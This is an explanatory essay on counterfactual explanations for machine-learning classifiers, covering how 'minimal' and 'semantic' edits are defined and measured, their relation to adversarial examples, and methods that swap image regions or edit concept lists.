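# Semantic and minimal edits in counterfactual explanations: what people prefer and why

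## What counterfactual explanations are and what "minimal" can mean

A counterfactual explanation explains a machine-learning model's decision by showing an altered version of the input that the model would have classified differently. The model is usually a classifier, a program that assigns an input, such as a loan application or a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. A counterfactual explanation describes how the classifier's output depends on its input, without describing the classifier's internal workings, which many other explanation methods try to convey.

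*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) introduced the idea to machine learning. In its example, an applicant who earns £30,000 a year is refused a loan, and the explanation is that they would have been offered it if they had earned £45,000. More generally, the explanation states that the model gave one score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have given another if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Wachter and colleagues added that an ideal explanation changes the values as little as possible. They took this from philosophical work on counterfactuals, which uses the term "closest possible world" for the world most like ours in which something is different.

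In a second example, from *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022), a classifier labeled a rough 28-by-28-pixel doodle of a helicopter as a mushroom. People who had to edit the doodle so that the classifier would get it right added rotor blades. Not every algorithm found an answer, but those that did changed a few pixels so slightly that a viewer would hardly notice.

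The two cases have the same geometry. Each loan applicant is a point on a plot, with income on one axis and length of employment on the other. The line where the classifier switches from refusal to approval is called the decision boundary, and any point on the approval side is a counterfactual for a refused applicant. The doodle is also a point, in a space with 784 axes, one for the darkness of each pixel, where the boundary is a surface rather than a line. In both spaces, an enormous number of points lie across the boundary (every application the lender would approve is one of them), so showing a single counterfactual requires a rule for picking it. The obvious rule is to pick the nearest point, and most of what follows depends on what "nearest" means.

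### Validity, distance, plausibility and faithfulness

A counterfactual is valid if the change alters the model's decision. If the model still rejects the application when the income field is changed to £45,000, the explanation is wrong. The doodle with rotor blades is also invalid if the model still classifies it as a mushroom, even if it looks like a helicopter to everybody.

Proximity is how close the altered input lies to the original, and it needs a distance. A common choice is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute changes over all features:

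$$d(x, x') = \sum_i |x_i - x'_i|$$

Here *x* is the original, *x′* is the altered version, and *i* runs over the features (income, debt and so on, or the 784 pixels). Sparsity measures how few features change, regardless of how much each one changes. *NICE* (2021), which presents an algorithm for finding counterfactuals, points out that the number of changed features is itself a distance, called L0, so sparsity is, strictly speaking, a special case of proximity.

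In practice, sparsity and proximity often go together. *counterfactuals* (2023), which describes a software package for the R programming language, explains that an input with only a few altered features tends to stay near the original. It also notes that proximity tends to conflict with validity, since nearby inputs tend to get similar predictions. But sparsity and total distance can also conflict, as the review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) observes. Suppose an applicant could get the loan either by earning £15,000 more, or by earning £5,000 more and owing £4,000 less. The first option changes only one feature, but the second is the smaller change in pounds. Usage does not settle which one is "minimal". *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reserves "minimality" for the number of changes and uses "similarity"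 for the distance, while Wachter and colleagues' "as little as possible" could mean either.

"Plausibility" covers two different things. Computed plausibility is an algorithm's measure of how close the altered input lies to real data. The *NICE* paper gives an example of advice that fails on this measure, which is to wait for a loan until the age of 140, far outside anything in the records. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, say that an applicant who follows the advice should end up with a credit profile like those of people who repaid their loans. Rated plausibility is how believable people say the altered input is, and researchers can only measure it by asking them.

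Delaney and colleagues observe that the designers of most methods claim plausibility in the second sense, usually based on intuition, and then support the claim with a computed score. Depending on the score, it measures how close the explanation is to the original, to the data, or to a prototype, which is a typical member of the new class. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence against using such scores in place of people's judgments. The study had 167 participants rate 85 explanations from three tables of data and compared the ratings with seven computed measures. The correlations were generally weak and varied from one table to the next. With only 25 or 30 explanations per table, the study could reliably detect large correlations but might have missed moderate ones, though a score used in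 place of people's judgments should correlate strongly with them.

Explanations can also be judged on faithfulness, meaning whether they show what the model relied on. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) reports a consensus that a faithful method accurately describes the model's underlying reasoning, though definitions vary in detail. Altmeyer and colleagues use a more technical definition. They call a counterfactual faithful if it is consistent with what the model has learned about the data, and plausible if it is consistent with the data themselves. Under this definition, if a model has learned something odd, its faithful counterfactuals will look odd too.

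An edit can be valid, meaning that it changes the model's label, without being faithful to how the model works. Suppose the doodle classifier responds only to the amount of ink in the top rows of the picture. Adding rotor blades puts ink there and flips the label to "helicopter", so the edit is valid. People who see it will wrongly conclude that the model detects rotor blades, when a blob of the same size in the same place would have worked as well.

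### The unit of an edit and its size

A minimal edit is the smallest change, by some stated distance, that alters the model's decision. Which edit is smallest can depend on the distance chosen, as two edits to the helicopter picture illustrate. Each pixel runs from 0 for white to 1 for black. One edit changes only the missing rotor blade, a black line 14 pixels long and two thick, while the other is a faint haze that shifts every pixel in the picture by 0.01. Suppose either edit would change the label. The last column gives the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

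| Edit | Parts added | Pixels changed | Sum of changes | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One black rotor blade | 1 | 28 | 28 | 5.3 |
| Every pixel shifted by 0.01 | 0 | 784 | 7.84 | 0.28 |

The rotor blade is a much smaller edit than the haze if we count the pixels changed, but the haze is smaller if we sum the changes or use Euclidean distance. If we count parts, the blade is one change and the haze is zero, because the haze neither adds nor removes anything a person could name. Nothing about the model or the drawing determines which of these measures is right.

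The smallest change can also be ambiguous in tabular data, even though features such as income and years in a job are already things people can name. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) shows that the problem arises when an algorithm has to compare one feature with another. A thousand dollars and a year of employment have no common scale, so the algorithm has to supply one, usually from the spread of each feature in the training data. One lender's data might equate one year on the job with $5,000 of income, and a competitor's with $10,000. An applicant might qualify with either lender by earning $8,000 more or working one more year. On the first lender's scale, the extra income is equivalent to 1.6 years, so the smallest change is to stay in the job another year. On the second lender's scale, it is equivalent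 to 0.8 years, so the smallest change is to earn more.

Barocas and colleagues prefer to measure a change by the money, effort or time it requires, though they concede that these differ from person to person. They also show that changing one feature in real life can change others. Someone who raises her income by moving to a better-paid job also resets her length of employment to zero, and may end up on the wrong side of the decision boundary after doing exactly what the explanation recommended. Someone who waits for a raise increases both her income and her length of employment, and may need less extra income than the explanation said.

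Edits differ in their unit of change, which may be pixels, words, table features, image parts or whole objects, and in their size, which only makes sense once the unit is fixed. A semantic edit is a change made in units a person can name, such as adding a rotor blade or removing a car from a street scene. Since "semantic" describes the unit and "minimal" describes the size, an edit can be both if distance is measured in parts and changing one part is enough. *Choose your Data Wisely* (2023) proposes roughly this, arguing that minimality should refer to the meaning of the data and not to the raw features, partly because the smallest edit in raw features may be an adversarial example, a change too slight for people to see.

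The literature often conflates the unit of an edit with its size. When people add a rotor blade and an algorithm adjusts a few pixels, the people's edit differs in unit and also changes far more pixels. If people favor the blade, they could want changes they can name, changes big enough to see, or both. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to vary one and hold the other constant, for instance by comparing the blade with a meaningless smudge of 28 black pixels. This is less of a problem with tabular data, where every edit is to a named feature and mostly the size varies. But because the unit barely varies, results from loan tables provide little evidence about whether people care about it.

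### What an explanation is for

Wachter and colleagues named three aims for a counterfactual explanation: to help a person understand a decision, to give grounds for contesting it, and to show what could change to get a better result next time. Their paper established the smallest change as the standard, but in it they conceded that the smallest change may not always be the most helpful, and suggested offering several different counterfactuals instead. In work on images, explanations can also help engineers find faults. Delaney and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that mistakes a round red postbox for a red light. The explanation might be that the car would not have made the mistake if the postbox had been square. A person may also want to learn a task from a model that is good at it, such as telling two similar species of bird apart.

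The four main purposes, then, are understanding the model, finding its faults, learning a task and getting a better decision. There is no reason to expect one kind of edit to be best for all of them. If slightly changing a few pixels makes a classifier label a helicopter as a mushroom, that edit is important to an engineer because it shows that the classifier is fragile. The same edit is useless to someone learning what helicopters look like, who needs a visible difference that also holds for other helicopters. For understanding the model, an edit's faithfulness to the model should matter more than its size or appearance.

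Advice on how to get a better decision, which researchers call recourse, must be something the person can carry out. Altmeyer and colleagues give the example of a young applicant, who cannot become older at will. Barocas and colleagues point out a conflict between giving good advice and showing whether a decision was fair. Good advice picks out features that are easy to change, but someone who wants to judge fairness may need to hear about the ones nobody can change. If a decision depended largely on race, an explanation that mentions only income and debt could be valid, actionable and small, yet it would hide the role of race, which the applicant most needed to know about.

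### How rarely researchers had asked people

Nearly all of these claims about what helps whom can be tested, but for a long time few researchers tested them. In 2021 Keane and colleagues reviewed 100 methods for producing counterfactual explanations and checked how many had been tested with users. Later papers cite different figures from this review. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) and *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) both say that 21% of studies included some user evaluation, while Delaney and colleagues, including Keane, give 31%.

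The 31% and 21% figures both appear in the review, but they measure different things. Of the 117 papers reviewed, 36 (31%) reported a user study of some kind. Some of those studies tested counterfactual explanations in general, with examples that came from no particular algorithm. Only 25 papers (21%) tested the specific method they proposed. That seems to be where the lower figure comes from, although the review's abstract presents it as a share of the 100 methods, which would be 25%. Delaney and colleagues also print the fraction behind their 31% as 36 out of 127, which would be 28%; the review has 117.

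The 7% figure that all three later papers repeat is a narrower count still. It covers the seven of the 100 method papers that compared one method with another in a user study. The abstract of Delaney and colleagues' paper uses it more loosely, for methods tested on users at all. The narrow reading is the relevant one for choosing between semantic and minimal edits, because most of the other studies compared a counterfactual with no explanation. Such a comparison can show that a counterfactual helps, but not whether a different edit would have helped more.

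A more recent count covers explainable AI as a whole. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers by keyword, found 253 with terms that suggested human involvement in the evaluation, and confirmed a human study in 128, or 0.7% of the total. This figure is not comparable with Keane and colleagues' percentages because it includes every paper with the right keywords, whether or not the paper proposed an explanation method. The keyword search will also miss studies that describe their participants in other terms.

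## How the smallest change is found, and why people may not see it

An algorithm that looks for the nearest point across the decision boundary has to balance validity against proximity. Wachter and colleagues put both into one formula, which many later methods extend:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here *f(x′)* is the model's output for the altered input, *y′* is the output we want (the score needed for a loan, say), and *d* is the distance between the altered input and the original. The prediction term, *(f(x′) − y′)²*, is zero when the model gives the output we want and grows with the size of the miss. The weight λ sets how much a miss matters. If λ is small, the total is lowest when the input barely changes and the output misses the target, so the algorithm solves the problem, raises λ, and solves it again until the output is close enough. Some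 later papers, including *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), put the weight on the distance instead, so a larger weight means a smaller edit.

The search uses gradient descent, the same procedure that trains a neural network, but it adjusts the input instead of the model's weights. At each step, the algorithm computes whether slightly increasing each feature would raise or lower the total, then moves all the features a little in the direction that lowers it. The search can get stuck at a point where every small step raises the total, even though a better solution exists elsewhere, so Wachter and colleagues ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. They suggested offering the runners-up as alternative explanations.

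### What each distance rewards

The distance *d* largely decides what kind of edit comes out. Four distances are common, and they differ in what they charge for.

- L0, the number of changed features, favors edits that touch few of them, however far each one moves.
- L1, the Manhattan distance, charges the same for each unit of change wherever it falls. The cheapest edit therefore spends its change on the few features that affect the score most, and leaves the rest alone.
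- L2, the Euclidean distance, squares each change, so large changes are disproportionately expensive. In squared terms, moving one pixel by 1 costs 1, while moving ten pixels by 0.1 each costs only 0.1. L2 therefore favors many small changes.
- L∞ records only the largest change to any single feature. Once one pixel has moved by some amount, all the others can move as far for free.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, notes that researchers have used L0 and L1 both for explanations that change few features and for attacks meant to go unnoticed. L2 and L∞ are common in attacks because changes spread over the whole picture often leave it looking unchanged.

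Wachter and colleagues showed that the choice of distance matters even with three features. Their small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. It predicted above-average grades for one student with a grade-point average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. With squared L2 on the raw numbers, the closest change that made the prediction average was to a grade-point average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Grade-point averages span only a few points, so a drop of more than five counted as a modest change. Dividing each squared change by the feature's spread in the data gave a more sensible 3.5 and 33.1. Wachter and colleagues recommend L1 with each change divided by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of its values from their median. With that distance, the grade-point average stayed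 at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4.

All three answers come from a search in which Wachter and colleagues restricted race to 0 or 1, the only meaningful values in the data. Their first search did not have this restriction and returned a race of 0.9 for the same student.

### A worked example with 784 pixels

The distance has a much stronger effect with images, and a very simple classifier shows why. Suppose it multiplies each of 784 pixels by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05, adds up the results, and changes its label if the total rises by 1. With white again at 0 and black at 1, darkening a pixel with a positive weight raises the total, and so does lightening one with a negative weight.

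For a score of this kind, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, give the L2-smallest step as

$$\delta = \frac{m}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

where *w* is the list of weights and *m* is the rise needed, here 1. The squared length of *w* is 784 × 0.05² = 1.96, so every pixel moves by 0.05 / 1.96, or about 0.026, in whichever direction helps. Each pixel contributes almost nothing, but 784 contributions of about 0.0013 add up to 1.

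Two other edits raise the score by exactly as much. One changes 20 pixels completely, from white to black or the reverse, each in the direction that raises the score. The other adds a stroke of 40 black pixels, as a person might draw. The stroke has to follow the shape being drawn, so some of its pixels will lower the score. If 30 raise it and 10 lower it, the net gain is 20 × 0.05 = 1.

| Edit | Pixels changed (L0) | L1 | L2 | Largest change (L∞) |
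|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel moved by 0.026 | 784 | 20 | 0.71 | 0.026 |
| 20 helpful pixels changed fully | 20 | 20 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Stroke of 40 pixels, 10 of them hurting | 40 | 40 | 6.3 | 1 |

A search that uses L2 will choose the first edit, which is much smaller by that measure. On the usual scale of 256 gray levels, that edit shifts each pixel up or down by six or seven levels, which is hard to see. With four times as many pixels and weights of the same size, each pixel would have to move only a quarter as far, so the change would be even harder to see.

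The same example shows what the weight λ does. With squared L2 as the distance and λ set to 1, the best compromise raises the score by only 0.66, and the label stays the same. With λ at 10 the rise is 0.95, and at 100 it is 0.995. The search approaches the step in the formula without quite reaching it, which is why it has to stop at "close enough". (Pawelczyk and colleagues name a particular weight at which the step becomes exact, but that value does not satisfy their own equation. The step is exact only in the limit where the distance counts for nothing next to the prediction.)

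I have ignored the fact that a white pixel cannot get any lighter. If half of the pixels could not change for this reason, the other 392 would each have to change by 0.051, and the L2 distance would be about 1.0, still far below that of the stroke.

The stroke is not the smallest change under any of the four distances, so the problem is not specific to L2. L0 is smallest for the 20 separate pixels, which would be specks scattered wherever the weights happen to be favorable. L1 is the same for the specks and the faint shift, but only because every weight here has the same size. If the weights varied, L1 would be smaller for the specks. The specks are as small as the stroke or smaller in every column, because part of the stroke's ink works against the new label. A distance that rewards sparsity can therefore make an edit visible, but it does not steer the search toward something a person could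 name.

### The same search as an attack

Someone who wants to fool a classifier without anybody noticing would run the same search. DeepFool, an algorithm for attacking image classifiers, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its label, and Wachter and colleagues called the result "a counterfactual by a different name". But they saw two differences. They said attackers use inappropriate distance measures, which mostly spread tiny changes over many variables. The altered images also seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they do not describe a world that could have existed. They concluded that researchers would have to understand that space better before counterfactuals could reliably explain decisions about images.

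Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both differences. They answer the point about distances by citing attacks that change a single pixel, which in most cases is enough to get an image assigned to at least one wrong class. This edit is as sparse as possible and people can see it, yet it explains nothing. They answer the point about possible worlds by noting that adversarial images still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera, so such images can exist. They argue that the two procedures are formally equivalent and differ only in what the input's units mean. "If your income had been higher" is an explanation because income means something to the applicant, whereas the redness of one pixel does not. On their view, a counterfactual can explain a decision even if the feature it names is a disgraceful basis for one. For example, a counterfactual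 that changes an applicant's race explains the decision and also gives a reason to overturn it.

Freiesleben thinks adversarial examples and counterfactuals differ by definition. An adversarial example has to be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. He imagines a perfect classifier that gives every image its true label. It would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, and the one for a picture of a 3 might be a similar-looking 9. He adds a second, less important difference. A counterfactual must be as close to the original as possible, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough. If an applicant saw an alternative that also changed her gender, when the other changes would have sufficed, she would wrongly conclude that her gender had counted against her.

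Freiesleben also replies to Browne and Swift. If attacks and explanations differed only in whether the units they change are meaningful, people who attack loan models could borrow the methods of people who explain them, but they have developed their own. In one approach, attackers ask experts which features are irrelevant to the decision and then alter those. In Freiesleben's example, an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. I doubt that this settles the matter. "Two more pets" is a change anyone can name, and on Browne and Swift's account it is a good explanation of a model that wrongly takes pets into account. The applicant can use this edit to attack the model, and the bank's engineer can use it to understand the model's decision.

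Pawelczyk and colleagues compared the edits that explanation and attack algorithms make. They proved that for linear scores, with suitable settings, Wachter and colleagues' search gives the same answer as DeepFool and another well-known attack. They then ran both kinds of algorithm on three tabular datasets on income, bail and credit. For each input in two of the datasets, they ranked the features by how each algorithm had changed them, and correlated the rankings. The average correlations were between 0.90 and 1.00 for algorithms of the same family, such as two that follow gradients in the original features, and fell as low as 0.63 between families. This is good evidence for the formal equivalence, especially because the data had named features, where one might expect the two fields to diverge most. The study did not test Freiesleben's main condition, because it did not consider whether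 the new labels were correct. It also did not include images.

Freiesleben's condition is an awkward guide to which changes people can see. Suppose an invisible change to a few pixels makes the classifier label the helicopter doodle "helicopter" instead of "mushroom". The new label is correct, so the change is not adversarial by his definition, and if it is also the smallest such change, it is a model counterfactual. The added rotor blades fail his condition of maximal closeness, so he would class them as a looser kind of contrast, though possibly still a useful one. Browne and Swift's criterion fits the viewer's experience better because it distinguishes the two changes by what they mean to a person.

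Freiesleben better explains why searches on images so often end in nonsense. The space of possible images is vast, the training images occupy a tiny part of it, and images from different classes lie far apart. The nearest point with another label is therefore likely to be in a region where the model had no training data and its labels are unreliable. Tables have fewer features with simpler dependencies between them, and sparse edits often leave those dependencies intact. Kuhl and colleagues add that whether the closest counterfactual looks like an adversarial attack depends on the model, the loss function and the weight given to distance.

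Freiesleben regards whether a better distance would solve the problem as an open empirical question, but he is skeptical, and I find his reason persuasive. Adversarial images look almost identical to the originals, so any distance that matches human judgment would also rate them as close, and the search would still find them. On this view, part of the problem is that the model has not learned the concepts people use to tell objects apart.

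### Pulling the search toward real data

If the closest points are often unlike real data, one remedy is to keep looking for a small change but penalize results that look unreal. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, do this in their contrastive explanations method, or CEM. It relies on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on real digits rebuilds digits well and other things badly, so its error can serve as a measure of how odd an image is. With δ for the edit, CEM minimizes

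$$c \cdot f(x, \delta) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 + \gamma\,\|x + \delta - \mathrm{AE}(x + \delta)\|_2^2$$

The first term pushes the model away from its original label. The next two, L1 and squared L2 penalties, keep the edit sparse and small, and the last is the autoencoder's error on the altered image. For counterfactuals, CEM also permits only additions, because it looks for something whose absence the decision depended on. In one example, adding a short horizontal line at the top of a handwritten 3 would change the model's answer to 5. A person could easily name that edit, although the formula operates only on pixels.

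The method needs a good autoencoder, which is not always available. Dhurandhar and colleagues left it out for a set of brain scans that was too small to train one, and for a table of company invoices because every permitted combination of values seemed reasonable.

A more basic weakness is that an autoencoder trained on all the digits accepts an image that looks like any digit, including the original one. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, show a handwritten 5 that a classifier read as a 3 after a sparse edit, though the autoencoder still rebuilt it as a clear 5. They make the same point with a house valued at under £500,000. Adding bedrooms in the data without increasing the floor area might lift a model's valuation above that figure. The altered house would resemble houses in general, but not those that sell for more than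 £500,000.

Their solution is to pull the search toward a prototype of the new class. They run the training images through the compressing half of the autoencoder, the encoder, which turns each image into a short list of numbers. For each class they take the images nearest to the original, five of them in the digit experiment, and average their lists. This average is the prototype, so it need not correspond to any actual picture. The algorithm picks the nearest prototype from another class and adds a penalty for the distance to it:

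$$\theta\,\|\mathrm{ENC}(x + \delta) - \mathrm{proto}\|_2^2$$

Van Looveren and Klaise tested several versions of the objective on handwritten digits, with 1,500 counterfactuals for each. To check whether a counterfactual resembled its new class, they trained a separate autoencoder on each digit and divided the error of the new digit's autoencoder by the error of the old one's, so a lower ratio is better. The average ratio was 1.56 for the plain objective, 1.36 with the autoencoder penalty and 1.16 with the prototype term instead. The number of search steps also fell, from 5,158 to 2,380 and 835. The prototype term can replace the prediction term, which helps when someone can query the model but not see inside it. Estimating the prediction term's gradient for a 784-pixel image takes 1,568 queries per step. Without the prediction term, each step needs only one query, to check whether the label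 has changed.

These gains are partial. A ratio above 1 means that the old digit's autoencoder still reconstructed the edited image better, and no version brought the average for the digits below 1.10. On a table of breast cancer measurements, though, the prototype term lowered the average ratio from 2.07 to 0.94. The ratio is a form of computed plausibility, though Van Looveren and Klaise call it interpretability, and they did not ask anyone to look at the pictures.

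The drawback of adding terms to the objective is a larger edit. The plain objective gave the sparsest results on both the digits and the cancer data, and each added term made the results less sparse. Some of the extra change is sensible. In the cancer data, the prototype term tended to change several measurements of the same attribute together, so when the largest radius among a patient's cell nuclei went up, the average radius did too.

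Revise, the method of Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019) in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, goes further by searching among the latent codes of a generative model instead of among pixels or table entries. A latent code is a short list of numbers that the generative model, a network, turns into an artificial example resembling its training data. Revise finds the code for the original input, then changes it in small steps, turning it back into an image or a table row each time, until the classifier's decision flips. The objective includes the distance between the result and the original, so Revise still looks for a small change, but only among examples the generative model can produce.

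The drawbacks are greater here. Delaney and colleagues point out that the generative model produces the entire output, so the result can look quite unlike the original, and that a small step in the code may alter many pixels at once. They also cite an earlier report that Revise found no counterfactual for 22% of handwritten digits. *Clarity*, a 2022 paper on a related method, found that the method's images were generally better and less noisy than those from pixel searches, but that some were still unrealistic.

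Joshi and colleagues illustrate the trade-off by asking what would have to change for a classifier to stop predicting that a client would default on a credit card. A competing method that favors sparsity altered only two entries, but one of them was the latest payment, which it raised from 80 to 6,010. Revise, applied to a neural network, altered seven entries less drastically, but it produced inconsistent values, with a latest bill of 2,060 and a largest bill in the past six months of 1,549. The generative model had learned roughly what clients look like, but not that a maximum cannot be smaller than any of the values it covers.

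A stricter option is to accept only examples that occur in the training data, as Kuhl and colleagues did for one group in an experiment on learning. This rules out invented combinations, but the nearest real example may be far from the original.

Greater realism does not separate explanations from attacks either, because attackers also search in the latent codes of generative models to make realistic fakes that are harder to spot. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed that one such attack and one such explanation method have the same objective if they share a generative model and every feature may be changed. In their tests on tabular data, the two methods' feature rankings had average correlations of 0.90 or more.

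## How edits are made in parts, objects and concepts

The searches described so far change pixels or table entries, and their penalties favor but do not guarantee changes that a person could name. Other methods fix the unit of change before the search begins, so they can exchange only regions of an image, objects on a list, or named attributes such as a smile. Most still look for the smallest change that alters the decision, but they measure it by counting regions, objects or attributes.

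### Swapping regions between two pictures

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, doubted that adjusting pixels directly would give interpretable results, so they worked with two photographs. In one example, the model labels the bird in the first photograph a Crested Auklet, and someone wants to know why it was not labeled a Red-faced Cormorant. The algorithm takes a second photograph, which the model does label as a cormorant, and looks for regions that would change the first photograph's label to cormorant if they replaced regions of it.

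The copying happens inside the classifier. The first half of the network turns a photograph into a coarse grid, 7 by 7 for the birds, in which each cell is a list of 512 numbers describing what the network has detected around that spot. The second half reads the grid and picks a class. An edit overwrites one cell of the original's grid with one cell of the donor's, from any position to any other:

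$$f(I^*) = (1 - a) \circ f(I) + a \circ P f(I')$$

Here *f(I)* and *f(I′)* are the grids of the original and the donor, and *a* is a list of zeros and ones that marks the cells to overwrite. *P* rearranges the donor's cells so that the right one is in each marked place, and the small circle means cell-by-cell multiplication. Overwriting all 49 cells would always produce the new class, because it turns the original into the donor. Goyal and colleagues therefore look for the smallest number of ones in *a* that still produces it. This number is again the L0 distance, counted over cells instead of pixels.

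The number of possible combinations of swaps soon becomes too large to check, so the search is greedy. With 49 cells in each grid, there are 2,401 possible single swaps. The algorithm tries them all, keeps the one that most raises the score of the new class, and repeats until the label changes. The result is only approximately minimal, because two swaps that work well together may each raise the score little alone. On handwritten digits, with a 4-by-4 grid, the search needed 2.67 swaps on average. On birds, it needed 7.4 when the donor's species was random and 5.3 when the two species had similar attributes. Even 5.3 cells are about a ninth of the grid, far more of the picture than a sparse pixel edit would change.

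The regions fell on the bird 97% of the time, usually near an annotated part such as the neck or a wing. But the two regions showed the same part in only 20% of cases. One swap replaced a bird's head with the donor's long legs. That edit changes as few cells as replacing a beak with a beak, and a viewer can easily see it. But it makes no sense as a change to a bird, so using units larger than a pixel is not enough to make an edit semantic.

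Goyal and colleagues illustrate a swap by pasting the donor's region into the original photograph. But the label changes for the edited grid inside the network, so a valid swap doesn't show how the classifier would label the pasted picture that viewers see.

Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, dealt with the mismatched parts. They added a second network, trained without labels, that gives similar descriptions to cells showing the same part of an animal. For cell *i* of the original and cell *j* of the donor, the match score is

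$$\mathcal{L}_s = \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot u'_j / \tau)}{\sum_{k} \exp(u_i \cdot u'_k / \tau)}$$

where *u* and *u′* are the second network's descriptions of the cells, *k* runs over all the donor's cells, and τ sets how sharply the score favors the best match. At each step the search now maximizes the log-probability of the new class plus 0.4 times the logarithm of this score, so replacing a head with legs becomes expensive. The bird classifier itself was a poor judge of parts. It had learned to tell one species' beak from another's, so it placed beaks far apart when the constraint needed them close together.

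Vandenhende and colleagues also let the search copy cells from several donor photographs instead of one. To limit computation, they discarded the worst-matching 90% of cell pairs before running the classifier on the rest. On the bird photographs, the full method raised the share of same-part swaps from 8.3% to 35.3%, while the average number of swaps fell from 5.5 to 3.9. However, their breakdown by component does not support the conclusion that the more meaningful edits were also the smaller ones.

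| Version of the method | Same-part swaps | Swaps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues' search | 8.3% | 5.5 |
| With the same-part term | 22.0% | 6.8 |
| With several donors | 13.8% | 3.5 |
| With both | 36.0% | 3.8 |
| With both, after discarding poor matches | 35.3% | 3.9 |

Adding the same-part term to make edits more meaningful always increased the number of swaps, by 1.3 with a single donor and by 0.3 with several. The fall in swaps came from the extra donors, which gave the search more beaks and wings to choose from. On photographs of dogs, the share of same-part swaps rose from 3.7% to 16.4%, and the full method needed slightly more swaps than the original, 6.6 against 6.3.

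Even the best version matched parts in little more than a third of its swaps. The low baseline of 8.3% also depends on how donors were chosen. Vandenhende and colleagues picked them at random from the species the classifier most often confused with the original, while some of the donors behind Goyal and colleagues' 20% were birds in a similar pose.

Even a matched swap can leave it unclear which difference changed the label, for example when the donor's beak is both longer and a different color. Vandenhende and colleagues therefore trained another classifier to name the part and the attribute that contributed most. The attribute it named distinguished the two species in 74.5% of cases, compared with 67.0% when it used Goyal and colleagues' swaps. Both teams also tested whether their swaps help people learn to recognize birds.

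### Editing a list of concepts

In *Conceptual Edits as Counterfactual Explanations*, Filandrianos, Thomas and colleagues (2022) edited a description of the image rather than the image itself. Their method needs a collection of images, each with a list of the things it shows, such as a bed, a lamp and a cat. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces a concept.

The size of each edit is the distance between two concepts in a hierarchy, counted as the number of links on the shortest path between them. For photographs, the hierarchy is WordNet, a database that arranges English words from the general to the specific. In the paper's small example hierarchy, cat and dog both sit directly under mammal, so replacing one with the other is an edit of size 2. Replacing a cat with an ant is an edit of size 4, because the path goes up through mammal to animal, then down through insect. Deleting a concept means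 replacing it with the root of the hierarchy, the most general concept, and inserting one means replacing the root with that concept.

For example, one room contains {bed, lamp} and the target room contains {sofa, lamp}. In an invented hierarchy, bed and sofa both sit directly under furniture and six links below the root. The lamp is in both rooms, so it needs no edit. Replacing the bed with the sofa takes two links, one up to furniture and one down to sofa. Deleting the bed takes six links and inserting the sofa takes another six, for a total of 12. The method reports the substitution because it takes fewer links.

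With longer lists, the algorithm also has to decide which concept should turn into which. Suppose the first room also contains a cat, seven links below the root, and that the paths from cat and sofa meet one link below the root. Replacing the cat with the sofa then costs 6 + 5 = 11. There are two sensible plans:

- Replace the bed with the sofa and delete the cat, for 2 + 7 = 9.
- Replace the cat with the sofa and delete the bed, for 11 + 6 = 17.

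This is a bipartite matching problem, which means pairing the members of one group with the members of another so that the total weight is as low as possible. Efficient algorithms solve it exactly, so editing the concept list doesn't require the greedy shortcut that region swapping needs.

This way of measuring edits favors substitutions. A path through the root is always available, so a substitution is never a larger edit than a deletion plus an insertion, and it is usually much smaller. Filandrianos and colleagues noticed the effect in scenes of colored blocks, where their explanations tended to keep the number of objects constant. A competing pixel-based method often led to scenes with many more objects.

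The method searches the collection for a picture that the classifier already assigns to the target class, rather than producing a new one. Filandrianos and colleagues divide the change in the classifier's output by the size of the conceptual edits, which favors small edits with large effects rather than simply the smallest edits. The route to the target may pass through intermediate pictures. One bedroom became a "computer room" in two steps, first gaining a person, then two more people and two more laptops.

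Some of the edits exposed faults in the classifier. Inserting a child turned a bedroom into a "playhouse", and inserting a cat turned one into a "veterinarian's office". In both cases the target photograph also showed a bedroom, which the classifier had misclassified. When Filandrianos and colleagues averaged the edits toward "computer room" over many pictures, they found that the edits added people but never laptops or computers. They suspected a bug, then found that most of the photographs with that label contained no computers, only people working in what looked like laboratories.

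However, this evidence doesn't show that the listed edit would change the label. The photograph with the cat does have the other label, but its walls, lighting and camera angle also differ from the original's, and any of these could have affected the classification. Nobody has run the classifier on the original bedroom with only a cat added.

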